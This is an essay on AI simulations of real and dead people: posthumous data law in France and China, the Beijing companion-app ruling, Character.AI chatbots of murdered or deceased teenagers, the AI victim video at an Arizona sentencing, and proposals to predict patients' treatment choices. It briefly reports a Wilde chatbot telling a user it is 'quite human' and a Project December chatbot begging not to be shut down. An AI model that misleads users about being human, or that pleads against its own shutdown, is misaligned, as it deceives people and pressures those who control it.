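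France is one of the exceptions. Since 2016 its data protection act has let people leave directives on the storage, erasure and disclosure of their data after death. A general directive covers all of a person's data, and they can lodge it with a certified third party. A specific directive goes to a particular company, which must get the person's specific consent and can't rely on acceptance of its standard terms. People can name someone to carry out their directives and can change them at any time. If they leave none, their heirs have narrower powers, mainly to settle the estate, close accounts and object to further use of the data.

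Denmark, by contrast, extends data protection for ten years after death. Spain lets relatives and heirs request access to the dead person's data, or its erasure, unless that person prohibited it.

If Martin had lived in Lyon, he could have directed his email provider to erase his messages or to keep them from his family. That would have deprived a simulation of much of its material. But the French law covers data and does not mention imitation, so it offers no obvious way to let a simulation tell his stories but not give advice. His directive would also not have affected the messages already on his cousin's phone. For years after the reform, the government did not issue the decree needed to set up the central register of general directives, so even a French provider that wanted to check for one had no central register to search.

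## Chatbots of real people made by strangers: a Beijing ruling and Character.AI

Joshua Barbeau had been engaged to the woman he simulated, and Ruth is Martin's daughter. Many other chatbots of real people come from users who never met them. On several platforms, anyone can create a chatbot from a name, a photograph and a short description, then share it publicly. If the person or a relative objects, the company can answer that a user made the chatbot. A Beijing court rejected that answer in a case about a television host. In the United States, two families found chatbots of their dead children on Character.AI and had them removed after complaining, but no court has decided whether the families had a right to the removal.

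### A television host as an AI companion

The Beijing case concerned a phone app for recording personal spending that also let users create "AI companions", according to LexBlog. Users gave the companion a name and a picture, chose its relationship to them, and decided what they and the companion would call each other. Many users based their companion on the same television host, who had not agreed to it.

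The company recommended the virtual host to other users and gave them a way to "train" it. These users uploaded captioned pictures and other material for the character to use in its replies. The app is older than ChatGPT, so the host's fans, rather than a language model, supplied much of what he appeared to say.

The host sued, and the Beijing Internet Court found that the company had infringed his rights in his name and portrait. It also found that the company had infringed his general personality right, which in Chinese law protects personal freedom and dignity where no more specific right applies. The court reasoned that the company had used his personality as a whole and had let strangers set the terms of what felt like a real relationship with him.

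US law has no close equivalent to that last finding, so Julia Angwin had to sue Grammarly over the use of her name, while the Beijing court could consider the imitation as a whole. But the host's name and face made the character recognisable, and the ruling leaves open whether a text imitation that used neither would infringe any rights.

The court ordered the company to apologise and to pay a little over 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), a small sum for a celebrity, for economic loss and emotional distress. China's Supreme People's Court later selected the ruling as a "typical case", according to China Justice Observer. China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* explains that typical cases guide lower courts but do not bind them, and that those without the Supreme People's Court's endorsement may carry less weight.

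### Why the company was responsible for what users made

The company argued that users had uploaded the pictures and that it only supplied the technology. This defence can work in China because, under the Civil Code, a platform that merely hosts other people's material is generally liable only if it knew or should have known about an infringement and did nothing.

The court held that the company was no longer a neutral host, because its product design and algorithms had encouraged and organised the uploads and determined how the app's main function worked. It therefore treated the company as a provider of the content. An app that offered only a blank text box would have been easier to defend, but this one asked users for a name, a face and a relationship, set them the task of improving the character, and promoted the result to people who had not made it.

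Tang (2023), in *注意力经济下陪伴式人工智能平台的侵权责任*, an article on the liability of companion platforms, would go a little further. A platform would still be liable only if it was at fault, but it would have to prove that it was not. That would help people in the host's position, who can't see how an app ranks and recommends its characters.

Another Chinese holding, summarised by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, concerns face-swapping apps. A developer that offers someone's portrait for this purpose without permission infringes that person's rights, even though users do the swapping. In the companion app case, users rather than the developer supplied the host's face, so the court had to rely more on the app's design.

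### Cloned voices and swapped faces

In September 2025, the Beijing Internet Court published the companion case with seven others in *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025). Several of the others help show how far Chinese protection extends.

One case involved a voice actor, Yin, who had made recordings for a media company. The media company owned the copyright in them and let a software company use them to build a synthetic voice. The court held that owning a recording does not give a company the right to let others clone the voice in it, and ordered both companies to pay compensation. The case resembles the dispute between two American voice actors and Lovo, except that Yin won a final judgment.

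In another case, a company selling books on family education commissioned a livestreamer to promote them. The livestreamer's video used footage of a well-known education expert and a clone of her voice. According to China IP Law Update's translation, the bookseller was jointly liable because it could review the video but did not do so carefully enough. A business that profits from an imitation may therefore be liable even if someone else made it.

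The protection has limits, though. A video blogger, Liao, sued the company behind an app that had turned Liao's videos into paid templates. The templates kept the make-up, clothing, lighting and movements but replaced Liao's face. The court found that this did not infringe Liao's portrait right, because viewers would recognise somebody else. It did find that the company had processed Liao's personal information without consent. Under California law, by contrast, Vanna White's claim over Samsung's robot went ahead even though the robot did not have her face.

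### Qiao Renliang and the relatives' claim

The host could sue for himself, but Qiao Renliang, a Chinese singer and actor, died in 2016. In March 2024, strangers posted AI videos on social media in which he appeared to speak to his fans. His father said that nobody had asked the family and that the videos reopened old wounds, and he wanted them taken down.

Article 994 of the Civil Code gives such a father a claim. If someone infringes a dead person's name, portrait, reputation, honour, privacy or remains, the spouse, children and parents can hold the infringer liable. Other close relatives, such as siblings and grandchildren, can do so only if the dead person has no living spouse, child or parent. The relatives do not need to register, and the dead person's likeness need not have been worth any money.

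I know of no judgment about the Qiao videos, so it is uncertain how a court would have applied the article to them. The claim seems strong, since the videos used his face and name without permission. It is less clear whether the general personality right, on which the television host's case largely rested, also survives death, because article 994 does not list it.

The article gives relatives a claim of their own and does not require them to follow the dead person's wishes. If Martin had lived in Beijing, Ruth could have stopped a stranger's chatbot of him, and her brother Paul, also Martin's child, might have been able to challenge hers. Neither would have had to consult the will. The article does not cover what happens if one child consents and the other objects.

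China's data protection law comes closer to respecting Martin's instructions. It lets close relatives consult, copy, correct or delete a dead person's data for their own legitimate interests, unless the person arranged otherwise while alive. Such an arrangement, like a French directive, would cover Martin's messages but not a chatbot's replies.

### China's rules for providers

Lawsuits come after the harm, but Chinese regulators have also imposed duties on companies in advance. Since January 2023, services that edit faces or voices have had to prompt users to inform the person concerned and get their separate consent. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated material. Shi and DiFranzo observe that none of these rules is based on the full set of relationships around a simulation of a dead person. Qiao's father already knew that the videos of Qiao were AI-generated, so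 a label would have given him no new information.

Two measures from 2026 deal more directly with software that acts like a person. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's guide, reports that five government departments issued interim measures on human-like interactive services on 10 April, in force from 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* says the interim measures cover AI that simulates human traits to provide ongoing emotional interaction, and exclude services such as customer support. Providers must meet content requirements, assess safety, take steps against addiction and give extra protection to minors and the elderly.

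These duties mainly protect the user. A companion app could limit its customers' hours, watch for signs of distress and still offer an unauthorised imitation of a television host, who would still have to seek a remedy under the Civil Code. The measures may also leave doubt about who has to comply. 董 和 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, welcome them as China's first dedicated rules on the subject but find the position of the regulated parties unclear, and want separate duties for direct and indirect providers. That distinction matters for a user-made character, which may involve an app, another company's model and an amateur who wrote the description.

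The other measure, on "digital virtual humans", is more promising for people whom strangers imitate. 段 and colleagues say it would fill a gap in the rules on virtual figures that present a personality. In April 2026 it was still a draft open for public comment.

The tighter rules have already affected products. Fortune (2026) reported in August that a ByteDance app was redirecting users of its former companion service to another ByteDance app. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told Fortune she doubted that the change would seriously disrupt such services, because companies were working on alternatives.

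### Two teenagers on Character.AI

Character.AI is an American platform where users create characters for other users to talk to. Hwb's *Character.AI*, a Welsh government guide for families, notes that the characters can be based on real people and can take voice calls.

Jennifer Ann Crecente was 18 when her ex-boyfriend murdered her in 2006. On 2 October 2024, her father, Drew, woke to a Google Alert about her, according to Business Insider's *An AI chatbot of a girl murdered in 2006 was created* (2024). It led him to a Character.AI chatbot with her name and photograph and, according to NDTV, a lively description written as though she were alive. The description contained errors, which he said were beside the point. He did not talk to the chatbot and did not recognise its creator's username.

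He emailed the company at once. His brother Brian, a journalist who founded the games site Kotaku, posted about it on X. The company replied publicly the same day that it was deleting the character, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The Daily Dot found that the chatbot had received 69 inquiries by then, while popular characters on the service had more than 20 million. Drew Crecente also sent a letter demanding that the company block any further attempt to recreate her.

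Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024, shortly after exchanging messages with a Character.AI chatbot of a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son's suicide* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in March 2025 Garcia discovered a chatbot of Sewell on the same platform. Her lawyers found several more with a simple search. The chatbots had his name and picture, and their automated messages included "help me" and a reference to his "AI girlfriend". The lawyers said one chatbot offered calls in his voice.

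The company removed the chatbots, saying that they broke its terms and that it was constantly adding to a blocklist meant to stop users from creating such characters. But Garcia had already been suing the company for five months, in one of the best-known lawsuits against any AI company. If the blocklist did not stop a user from making a chatbot with Sewell's name and face, it probably would not have stopped one of a child whose parents had never been in the news.

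The removals were quick by the platform's standards. The Verge's *Go Read This* (2024) reports Wired's finding that Character.AI could take a week to investigate and remove a chatbot. Brian Crecente had a public following, and Garcia had lawyers and reporters. Drew Crecente had apparently set up an alert for his daughter's name, but it could find the chatbot of her only because the chatbot was public. He would probably never have known about it if the user had kept it private.

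### What a private family can claim in the United States

Neither family has a claim like the one article 994 would give them. In the US, libel and privacy claims generally end at death, and legislatures wrote the right of publicity with celebrities in mind.

In Texas, where Jennifer lived, the right lasts for fifty years after death, but only if the person's likeness has commercial value at death or gains it later. Her father could argue that a company that earns money from conversations had shown that her likeness has such value. With 69 inquiries, the sum would be tiny, and he would be asking a court to put a monetary value on his daughter's likeness in order to stop people from using it.

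Florida's statute would probably govern Sewell's likeness. Unless the dead person authorised someone in writing, it gives the claim to a surviving spouse or children. Sewell, who was 14, had neither, and the statute does not list parents.

Drew Crecente's letter pointed to another legal theory, intentional infliction of emotional distress. A parent would have to prove that the conduct was outrageous, that the defendant intended to cause severe distress or recklessly disregarded the risk of it, and that the parent suffered severe distress. This theory fits the company less well than the anonymous user who made the chatbot, because the company may not have known that the chatbot existed. The claim against the company would be much stronger if it ignored a complaint. Experts quoted by Wired doubted that a chatbot removed within a week would cause enough harm to support a legal claim, however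 upsetting it was.

Character.AI might also invoke Section 230, the federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The user supplied Jennifer's name, photograph and description, but the company's model wrote the replies, and courts have not settled whether the law covers those replies.

Copyright may be the most practical tool for a parent who took the photograph. The company has a takedown procedure for copyright claims, so the parent could have the picture removed without proving distress or commercial value. The chatbot could still stay online with a different picture.

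The reasoning in the Beijing case would partly help these families. Character.AI contributed more of the speech than the bookkeeping app did, because its model wrote every reply. But the Beijing company recommended the host's chatbot to other users, and nothing suggests that Character.AI promoted Jennifer's. A court following the same reasoning might hold Character.AI responsible for a popular chatbot of a celebrity, but not for an obscure one of a murdered teenager until someone complained.

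Garcia's lawsuit, which concerned her son's death, did not resolve any of this. The parties settled in January 2026 on terms that are not public.

### Character.AI's current rules and the sale

Character.AI's community guidelines now bar users from impersonating public figures or private individuals, or using someone's name, likeness or persona "without permission or outside of permissible contexts". ConductAtlas' *Impersonation Prohibition*, which quotes the clause from a copy made in May 2026, notes that the company does not define those contexts. ConductAtlas found the same text in October. The terms of service, last updated in August 2025, are a little clearer. They allow unauthorised use of a real person's likeness for parody or commentary and forbid deepfakes in voice features, according to Terms.Law's *Score Breakdown by Category* (2026), an automated review.

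In practice, Character.AI mostly removes characters after they appear. TechRadar's *Why your favorite fictional AI friends are vanishing from Character.AI* quotes the company as saying that it looks for violations itself and responds to reports, using blocklists that it updates regularly. But it does not appear to ask users for evidence of permission before a character goes live. Since November 2025 it has barred under-18s from open-ended chat, which protects young users but not young people whom adults imitate.

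Under Character.AI's terms, users own the characters they create but grant the company a permanent licence to use them for any purpose. Terms.Law adds that the company may keep a popular public character running after the user who created it has deleted their account. A user who regrets imitating someone might therefore be unable to withdraw the character, and the person imitated would still have to complain.

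A parent who opens an account to search for chatbots of their child may also limit their right to sue. The terms send disputes to private arbitration unless the user opts out by email within 30 days, and they require claims to be brought within a year. Whether these terms would cover a claim over a dead child's likeness is debatable, but a parent who never signed up would not have to argue about it.

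The platform these rules govern may soon have a new owner. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) cites legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. On 2 December the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million. Disney bid $20 million for some other assets, including a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. A court will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

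Adult users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The announcement does not mention the people whom those characters imitate. The buyer has committed to the existing safety standards, but buyers in bankruptcy sales usually take assets free of most claims against the seller. A family that persuaded Character.AI to block a name should ask the new owner to confirm the block is still in place.

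### Asking first or removing later

Some platforms have stricter rules. Cantina's *Community Guidelines and Policies* prohibits bots that impersonate real individuals without their express consent. A platform that enforced this rule before publication would have blocked the bot that Drew Crecente was alerted to.

Requiring consent hinders uses for which nobody can or would give it. Oscar Wilde, who died in 1900, cannot consent to a chatbot, and Senator Hale is not going to approve a satirical one that declares war on potholes. Biographers have never needed their subject's permission, and a Wilde chatbot that answers students' questions about his trial is partly biography. China's Civil Code allows some unauthorised uses of a person's image, such as news reporting and classroom teaching, but has no general exception for satire. Its rule on relatives can also apply long after a person's death.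 Wilde had a grandson born in 1945, and grandchildren count as close relatives under Chinese law.

Role-play has problems that permission would not solve. Phillips reports in *The Ticker Tape* that he asked a Wilde chatbot on Character.AI in November 2026 whether it was human, and it answered, "I am quite human, I assure you". The platform should state clearly, outside the role, that the chatbot is not human, whether or not Wilde's descendants approve of it.

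Removing chatbots only after a complaint allows for Wilde and for Hale's potholes, but families have to find the imitations themselves, as they did on Sora. The NO FAKES Act's takedown system would not help them with a chatbot that only produces text. Complaints can also suppress satire, and blocklists can have a similar effect. Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators* describes Character.AI restrictions that applied to recognisable cultural figures in general, and suggests that the company may have been trying to limit its liability.

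A better rule would depend on who the person is. JanitorAI, a rival platform, forbids depictions of real private individuals but allows depictions of widely recognised celebrities. It does not count influencers, streamers or sex workers as celebrities, so its rule would protect Caryn Marjorie but also prevent anyone from satirising her. The rule is almost the reverse of California's law on the dead, which does not cover people like Martin.

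I think JanitorAI has the better starting point in requiring permission. A stranger's chatbot of a private person rarely adds anything to satire or history, so little is lost by requiring permission, while the harm to a family can be severe. The exceptions mostly involve people who died long ago. A historian who wants to build a chatbot from an unknown soldier's letters from 1916 should not have to find the soldier's great-grandchildren, so the requirement should lapse at some point, perhaps when nobody who knew the person is likely to be alive. News coverage of a death should not turn a private person into a public figure, because murder victims would then lose protection when their deaths were reported.

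Character.AI told Fortune that users created hundreds of thousands of characters a day, which makes checking them all unrealistic. Spending a minute on each of 300,000 characters a day would take 625 people working eight-hour shifts. But most characters are fictional. If software flagged those that combined a realistic photograph with a full name, and these were one in a hundred, six or seven people could check them before they became public. Some would still get through, particularly where a user had changed the spelling of the name or used a drawing, so families would still need a way to complain. After a valid complaint, the platform should compare new characters with the photograph and description as well as the name, which is roughly what Drew Crecente asked for in 2024.

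## When a simulation is used to say what the person would want

Some people have wanted a judge or a doctor to act on a simulation's output because it might show what the imitated person would want. The output could serve as evidence of the person's wishes, to be weighed like a friend's recollection. Treating it as the person's own decision, as binding as a signature, is a much bigger step, and accuracy alone does not justify it.

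### Christopher Pelkey's statement

In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed 37-year-old Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona. A jury later convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. *After an Arizona man was shot*, from The Public's Radio, reports that ten people spoke in support of Pelkey at the sentencing in May 2025, and that an AI video of him came last. The video used a copy of Pelkey's voice to thank the speakers, tell Horcasitas that the two of them could probably have been friends in another life, and express a belief in forgiveness.

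Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote every word of the script, and the AI supplied a face and a voice. *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) reports that she meant the script to sway the judge. Her husband made the video, according to KYMA's *Arizona Court of Appeals orders resentencing in road-rage case* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the judge's response at length. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven. Judge Todd Lang said he loved the AI, called it genuine, and found that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" matched the character other speakers had described. He added, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence." Pelkey had not asked for any sentence, so the judge was drawing a conclusion from something Wales had left out of her script.

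Lang then imposed ten and a half years, the longest term available to him, which is odd after a message of forgiveness. He may have had other reasons, or the video may have made Pelkey so vivid and likeable that his death seemed a greater loss. The second explanation would fit Wales's stated goal of humanising her brother.

### Why the appeal court rejected the video

On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. Horcasitas had not objected to the video at the hearing, so he had to meet the demanding standard of "fundamental error". The court had no doubt that the video affected the sentence, though it could not tell exactly how, and it found the resulting procedure unfair.

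The state and the family had argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales and no different from other videos shown at sentencings, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). The state also argued that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to Pelkey, her brother, and the script was consistent with a statement he had written, which another brother read in court.

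The court objected mainly to attributing the statement to Pelkey, because in its view the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what his family believed he would have said and his own opinions. The likeness said at the start that it was an AI recreation, but then called the video a true representation of him, and the court held that no disclaimer could cure that. Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, notes that the court did not object to the genuine footage of Pelkey in the same video. The court also distinguished an earlier case in which a judge had seen photographs of a murdered police officer's children at his grave, because those photographs, though also emotional, showed something that had happened.

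Wales says that Judge Lang spoke for about half an hour and that a soundbite misrepresents him. She also points out that no jury saw the video. Both points have some merit, but the opinion's excerpt of Lang's remarks refers to the video several times, and Lang, an experienced judge, still spoke as if he had heard from Pelkey.

By early October no court had set a date for the new sentencing, which Lang is due to conduct. Wales is prepared to read the same script aloud herself. That would be an improvement, because Lang would be listening to a sister's opinion of her brother and could weigh it accordingly.

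The ruling protects Horcasitas, and it does not depend on whether Pelkey would have wanted to be simulated or would have forgiven his killer. A family that wanted revenge could have used the same software to make a simulated Pelkey demand the maximum sentence, and a judge who had never met him would have had no better way to check whether he would have wanted that.

### Predicting a patient's treatment choices

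A language model trained on Pelkey's messages could have drafted the statement instead of Wales. Wales would then have had less control over the wording, though she might still have chosen which messages to train it on. Medical ethicists have proposed a similar method for patients who cannot speak for themselves.

When a patient can't make a decision and has left no instructions, doctors commonly turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who tries to choose as the patient would have. This standard is called substituted judgment. Surrogates often misjudge what the patient would want. In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies that compared patients' answers to hypothetical choices with their surrogates' predictions. The surrogates were right 68% of the time.

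Annette Rid and Wendler later proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, which would estimate a patient's choice from the choices of people similar in characteristics such as age and sex. Critics objected that this treats the patient as a sample of a demographic group. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, responded by proposing a Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4.

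To build P4, developers would fine-tune a language model on material the patient had produced, such as emails, social media posts and records of earlier treatment decisions. If she lost the ability to decide, her doctors would describe her condition and the options, and the model would predict which option she would choose. Her surrogate could consider that prediction along with everything else the family knew. Earp and colleagues presented P4 as an aid to surrogates, and as a proposal that still needed building and testing.

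The ethical case for P4 is fairly strong. If it were more accurate than relatives, more patients would get the treatment they wanted. It might also relieve relatives, many of whom suffer lasting guilt or stress after making such decisions. And using a prediction based on the patient's own values would respect her as an individual more than using a demographic average.

The most common objection is that a prediction is not consent. A man may know that his neighbour would lend him her car, but he does not have permission until she gives it. This is true, but it applies equally to a surrogate's guess. The surrogate differs because the patient or the law has given her a role. She can also ask the doctors questions, notice that something has changed, and answer for her choice afterwards. The objection is therefore much stronger against letting P4 decide than against letting a surrogate consult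 it.

More seriously, the model may reflect other people's choices while appearing to reflect only the patient's. A son might supply the cheerful family chat but leave out his mother's messages to her oldest friend about how much she feared hospitals. Developers train general-purpose models to be careful about death and self-harm, which could tilt predictions towards treatment. The doctor's description of the options also affects the prediction. Everyone in the Pelkey case could find out that Wales had written the script, but a surrogate reading P4's output might not know why it favoured ventilation.

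The patient's records may also contain nothing relevant. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) found that simulators of people using AI assistants fill gaps in the description of a person with assumptions, which often produce generic behaviour. They improved the descriptions by comparing each simulated conversation with the real one, and after one round the average fidelity score rose from 3.4 to 4.9 out of 10. If a patient has never faced a decision about ventilation, doctors have no real choice to compare with the simulated one.

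Patients also care about more than accuracy. Some would rather have a husband or daughter decide, even if a model would predict their wishes better.

### How closely simulations match people

Park and colleagues reported in 2024 that simulations built from two-hour interviews were 85% accurate, relative to how consistently participants repeated their own answers. The participants took the General Social Survey twice, two weeks apart, and gave the same answers about 81% of the time. The simulations matched their answers about 69% of the time, which is 85% of 81%. Simulations given only demographic details scored about 71% on the same relative scale, so the interview helped, but much of the score did not depend on it.

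Later tests were less encouraging. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) summarises 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, who tested simulations built from more than 500 survey answers per person. Across 164 outcomes, the simulations' responses correlated with the real people's at only 0.20 on average. Squaring that figure suggests that the simulations accounted for about 4% of the differences between people. They did only modestly better than a model given no information about the individual.

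The two results are compatible. If 80% of patients would refuse long-term ventilation, a program that always predicts refusal will be right 80% of the time but wrong about every patient who would accept. High accuracy would therefore not be enough to recommend P4. Its developers would have to show that it can identify the patients who differ from the majority.

Wellyanto and colleagues tested imitation directly with what they call the Personal Imitation Game. An interrogator chats by text for up to ten minutes with a friend, who is the target, and an impersonator who also knows the target. The interrogator then has to say which is which.

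Ten groups of three people who knew one another well were the first to play the game. Interrogators picked the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not distinguishable from guessing. Those who picked wrong still reported an average confidence of 72%. The group with the closest relationships got all three of its rounds wrong.

The team then built a simulation of the lead author using Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model. The simulation could retrieve passages from more than 434,000 messages he had sent or received over about ten years, and its prompt contained a personality test, notes on his writing style and a short autobiography. Twenty of his friends and colleagues took part in the study.

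| Interrogator chose between | Result | Probability of a result at least this uneven by chance |
|---|---|---|
| The simulation and a friend imitating the author | Chose the simulation in 7 of 10 rounds | 34% |
| The author and the simulation | Chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds | 26% |

The samples behind both results were too small to detect anything but a large effect, and Wellyanto and colleagues treat the figures as suggestive. The figures do not show that the simulation beat the author's friends, or that interrogators could tell it from the author. A current model might well do better.

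For treatment decisions, the topics of conversation are a bigger limitation than the sample. To avoid questions that would make the game too easy, the team had players discuss problems such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. In the human rounds, players identified one another mostly by cues such as word choice, typing habits and sociability, and rarely mentioned values or preferences. A simulation could therefore win every game and still be useless for predicting whether its subject would accept a ventilator.

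This should also make people wary of a relative's feeling that a statement "sounds just like him". Even close friends can be confidently wrong about a voice they know. Lang, who called the Pelkey video genuine, had never met Pelkey.

### A signed refusal against a prediction

Suppose Helen is 71, lives in England and has chronic lung disease. Three years ago, after watching a friend die on a ventilator, she signed a refusal of ventilation in front of a witness. The document states that it applies even if her life is at risk. She now has pneumonia and is unconscious. Her son has a P4 trained on her emails, and it predicts that she would accept a week on a ventilator. She has recently written a lot about her new grandson and about a neighbour who recovered well from intensive care.

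English law favours the document. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a valid refusal that covers the situation has the same effect as if Helen had made it today, with capacity. Substituted judgment leads to the same result, because surrogates and predictors are meant for cases where the patient left no instructions, and Helen left some. She signed because she expected to be unable to speak one day and did not want other people guessing. If a prediction could override her signature, she would have no way to prevent such guessing.

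It is tempting to add that the document is simply more reliable than the model, but that depends on how many people change their minds without saying so. Suppose P4 is right 80% of the time, both for people who would still refuse and for people who would now accept. Here is how it would do with 100 patients who had all signed a refusal like Helen's:

| | If 10 have changed their minds | If 30 have changed their minds |
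|---|---|---|
| Would now accept, and P4 predicts acceptance | 8 | 24 |
| Would still refuse, but P4 predicts acceptance | 18 | 14 |
| Share of P4's acceptance predictions that are right | 8 of 26, or 31% | 24 of 38, or 63% |

At 20 out of 100, P4's prediction of acceptance would be right exactly half the time. A 2014 review by Catherine Auriemma and colleagues found that in most studies more than 70% of patients kept the same preferences about end-of-life care, and that people who had planned ahead were more consistent. So the true figure for people like Helen could plausibly be above or below 20. The document should prevail even if the figure is above 20, because the main argument for following it is that the decision is hers.

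A serious counterargument is that a mistaken refusal seems worse than a mistaken treatment, because doctors can switch a ventilator off after a week but cannot bring Helen back. But a week on a ventilator is exactly what Helen refused, knowing that refusing it could kill her. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser has argued that people's interests can change so much, particularly with dementia, that an old directive should no longer bind them. Her argument relies on the patient's present condition and experience, and a model trained on old emails is poor evidence of either.

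The prediction could still be useful if it prompts someone to look for better evidence. Under the Act, a refusal is invalid if the person has since done something clearly inconsistent with it. It also does not apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the person did not anticipate circumstances that would have changed their decision. If P4 leads Helen's son to an email in which Helen told her sister she was tearing up the form, the doctors should take the email very seriously. The Act lets them keep her alive while a court resolves a real doubt.

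An English court dealt with such a doubt in 2003. A young woman brought up as a Jehovah's Witness had signed a refusal of blood transfusions. When she became dangerously ill, her father gave evidence that she had since become engaged to a Muslim man and promised to convert to his religion. The judge ruled that doctors could give her blood. This evidence of what she had said and done since signing was much stronger than a prediction that she was the sort of person who might change her mind would have been.

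Helen could also have settled the question herself by adding a sentence to the form. In 1992 Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients how much freedom their doctors and surrogates should have to override a directive if that seemed best for the patient. Thirty-nine percent said none, and 31% said complete freedom. People evidently differ a lot on this, so a form could ask whether a relative may depart from it and whether that relative may rely on a model. If Helen had agreed to both, her son could act on the prediction with authority she had given him by signing.

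### Could a simulation consent to its own use?

Martin's will forbids his simulation to give advice. Suppose Ruth asks the simulation whether Martin would make an exception for her, and it replies that of course he would. This may be a good guess if Martin could never refuse her anything. But the ban exists to limit what the simulation may say, and it would not do that if the simulation could waive it.

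The reply is also easy to influence. The provider wrote the hidden prompt and earns money as long as Ruth subscribes. Ruth chose the letters and worded the question. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so she could keep asking until she got the answer she wanted.

Asking a simulation to approve its own continued use has the same defect. Suppose a studio's ten-year licence for an actress's voice is about to expire, and the studio asks her simulation whether she would like to renew. Under the NO FAKES Act, as the Senate committee approved it, the studio would need her signature or, after her death, that of whoever holds the right to her voice. The simulation's "yes" would not meet that requirement. At most, the studio could show the reply to the actress or her heirs, who would have good reason to ignore it because the studio runs the software that produced it.

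But a living person can decide some things in advance and have software apply those decisions. The actress might set up an AI copy to accept audiobook work at a stated price and turn down advertising. When the copy accepts an audiobook, the consent is hers, because she set the terms. The copy cannot add advertising to those terms, even if it predicts with high confidence that she would approve. The law treats human agents in much the same way, and their authority ordinarily ends when the person they represent dies. If she wanted the copy to have some influence after her death, she could direct her executor to consult it. The executor would then make the decision and could disregard any output that conflicted with her will.

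A simulated refusal has no more authority than simulated agreement. The Project December user whose chatbot begged not to die had no duty to keep paying for it, and Ruth would have no duty to delete a chatbot that said it wanted to stop. She should probably take the refusal a little more seriously than agreement, though, because neither she nor the provider had any reason to steer the chatbot towards it. Pausing the service for a week would also do her very little harm, and she could use that week to read the letters she had uploaded. If one of them shows that Martin came to hate the idea of being simulated, she should act on that letter.

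## The arguments for putting each party first

Doctors who ignored Helen's signed refusal would wrong a living patient, but many of the people AIs imitate are dead, and it is less obvious what anyone owes them.

Suppose Walter, a retired surveyor with a terminal illness, records long interviews for a company that builds simulations of people. He signs a form that allows his simulation to chat with his grandchildren and bars it from making political endorsements. A year after his death, his widow, Irene, asks it how he would vote in the election for mayor. His son, Daniel, wants the company to delete it. The company is about to replace the language model it runs on. Walter, his survivors and the provider each have a serious claim to make the final decision, and some scholars would divide authority among them.

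### Interests that survive their owner

The case for putting Walter first is simplest while he is alive. Young (2026), in *“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated*, argues that living people have a presumptive claim against anyone who builds or uses an interactive simulation of them without permission. In one of Young's examples, from *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, an engineer has the ship's computer simulate another engineer from her technical records. He grows attached to the simulation and later meets the real woman, who is angry when she finds out. He was entitled to read her records, but Young holds that permission to know about someone does not include permission to create an interactive copy of them. Young thinks even a private simulation that its maker uses once and deletes infringes the claim slightly, though satire, research or medical training can outweigh the claim.

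Young bases this claim on the autonomy of living people, and concedes that it does not apply as straightforwardly to the dead. The ancient Epicureans gave the classic reason for doubt, which is that people no longer exist once they are dead. If they were right, a simulated endorsement cannot harm Walter.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg offers a solution in *Harm and Self-Interest*. He defines harming people as setting back their interests, and having an interest in something as having a stake in how it turns out. He also distinguishes between fulfilling a want, which happens when the thing wanted comes about, and satisfying it, which happens when the person feels content because they believe it has. Dead people can't feel satisfaction, but events can still fulfil or defeat many of their wants.

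Some interests end at death, such as Walter's interest in hearing his grandchildren laugh. But he also wanted them to know his stories and nobody to use his good name in politics. Feinberg counts reputation, causes and the welfare of loved ones among the interests that survive. A strong wish is not enough to create an interest, because most football fans badly want their team to win without having a personal stake in the result. An interest requires a deep and stable want, and a form that Walter signed after weeks of interviews is better evidence of one than a joke about chatbots over dinner.

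Feinberg's best argument compares two cases. In the first, someone spreads a lie about a living man among hundreds of people in a distant region, and he never finds out. Most people would say the lie harms him, although he feels nothing. In the second, the man is dead when the lie spreads. Feinberg asks why the man should have to know about the lie for it to harm him after his death, if he didn't have to know about it while he was alive.

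Ernest Partridge, another philosopher, accepted that either both cases involve harm or neither does, and reluctantly concluded that neither does. *The interests of the dead* summarises his reasoning that an interest needs someone to have it, so a debt to the dead would be absurd: "We owe X to P, and there is no P."

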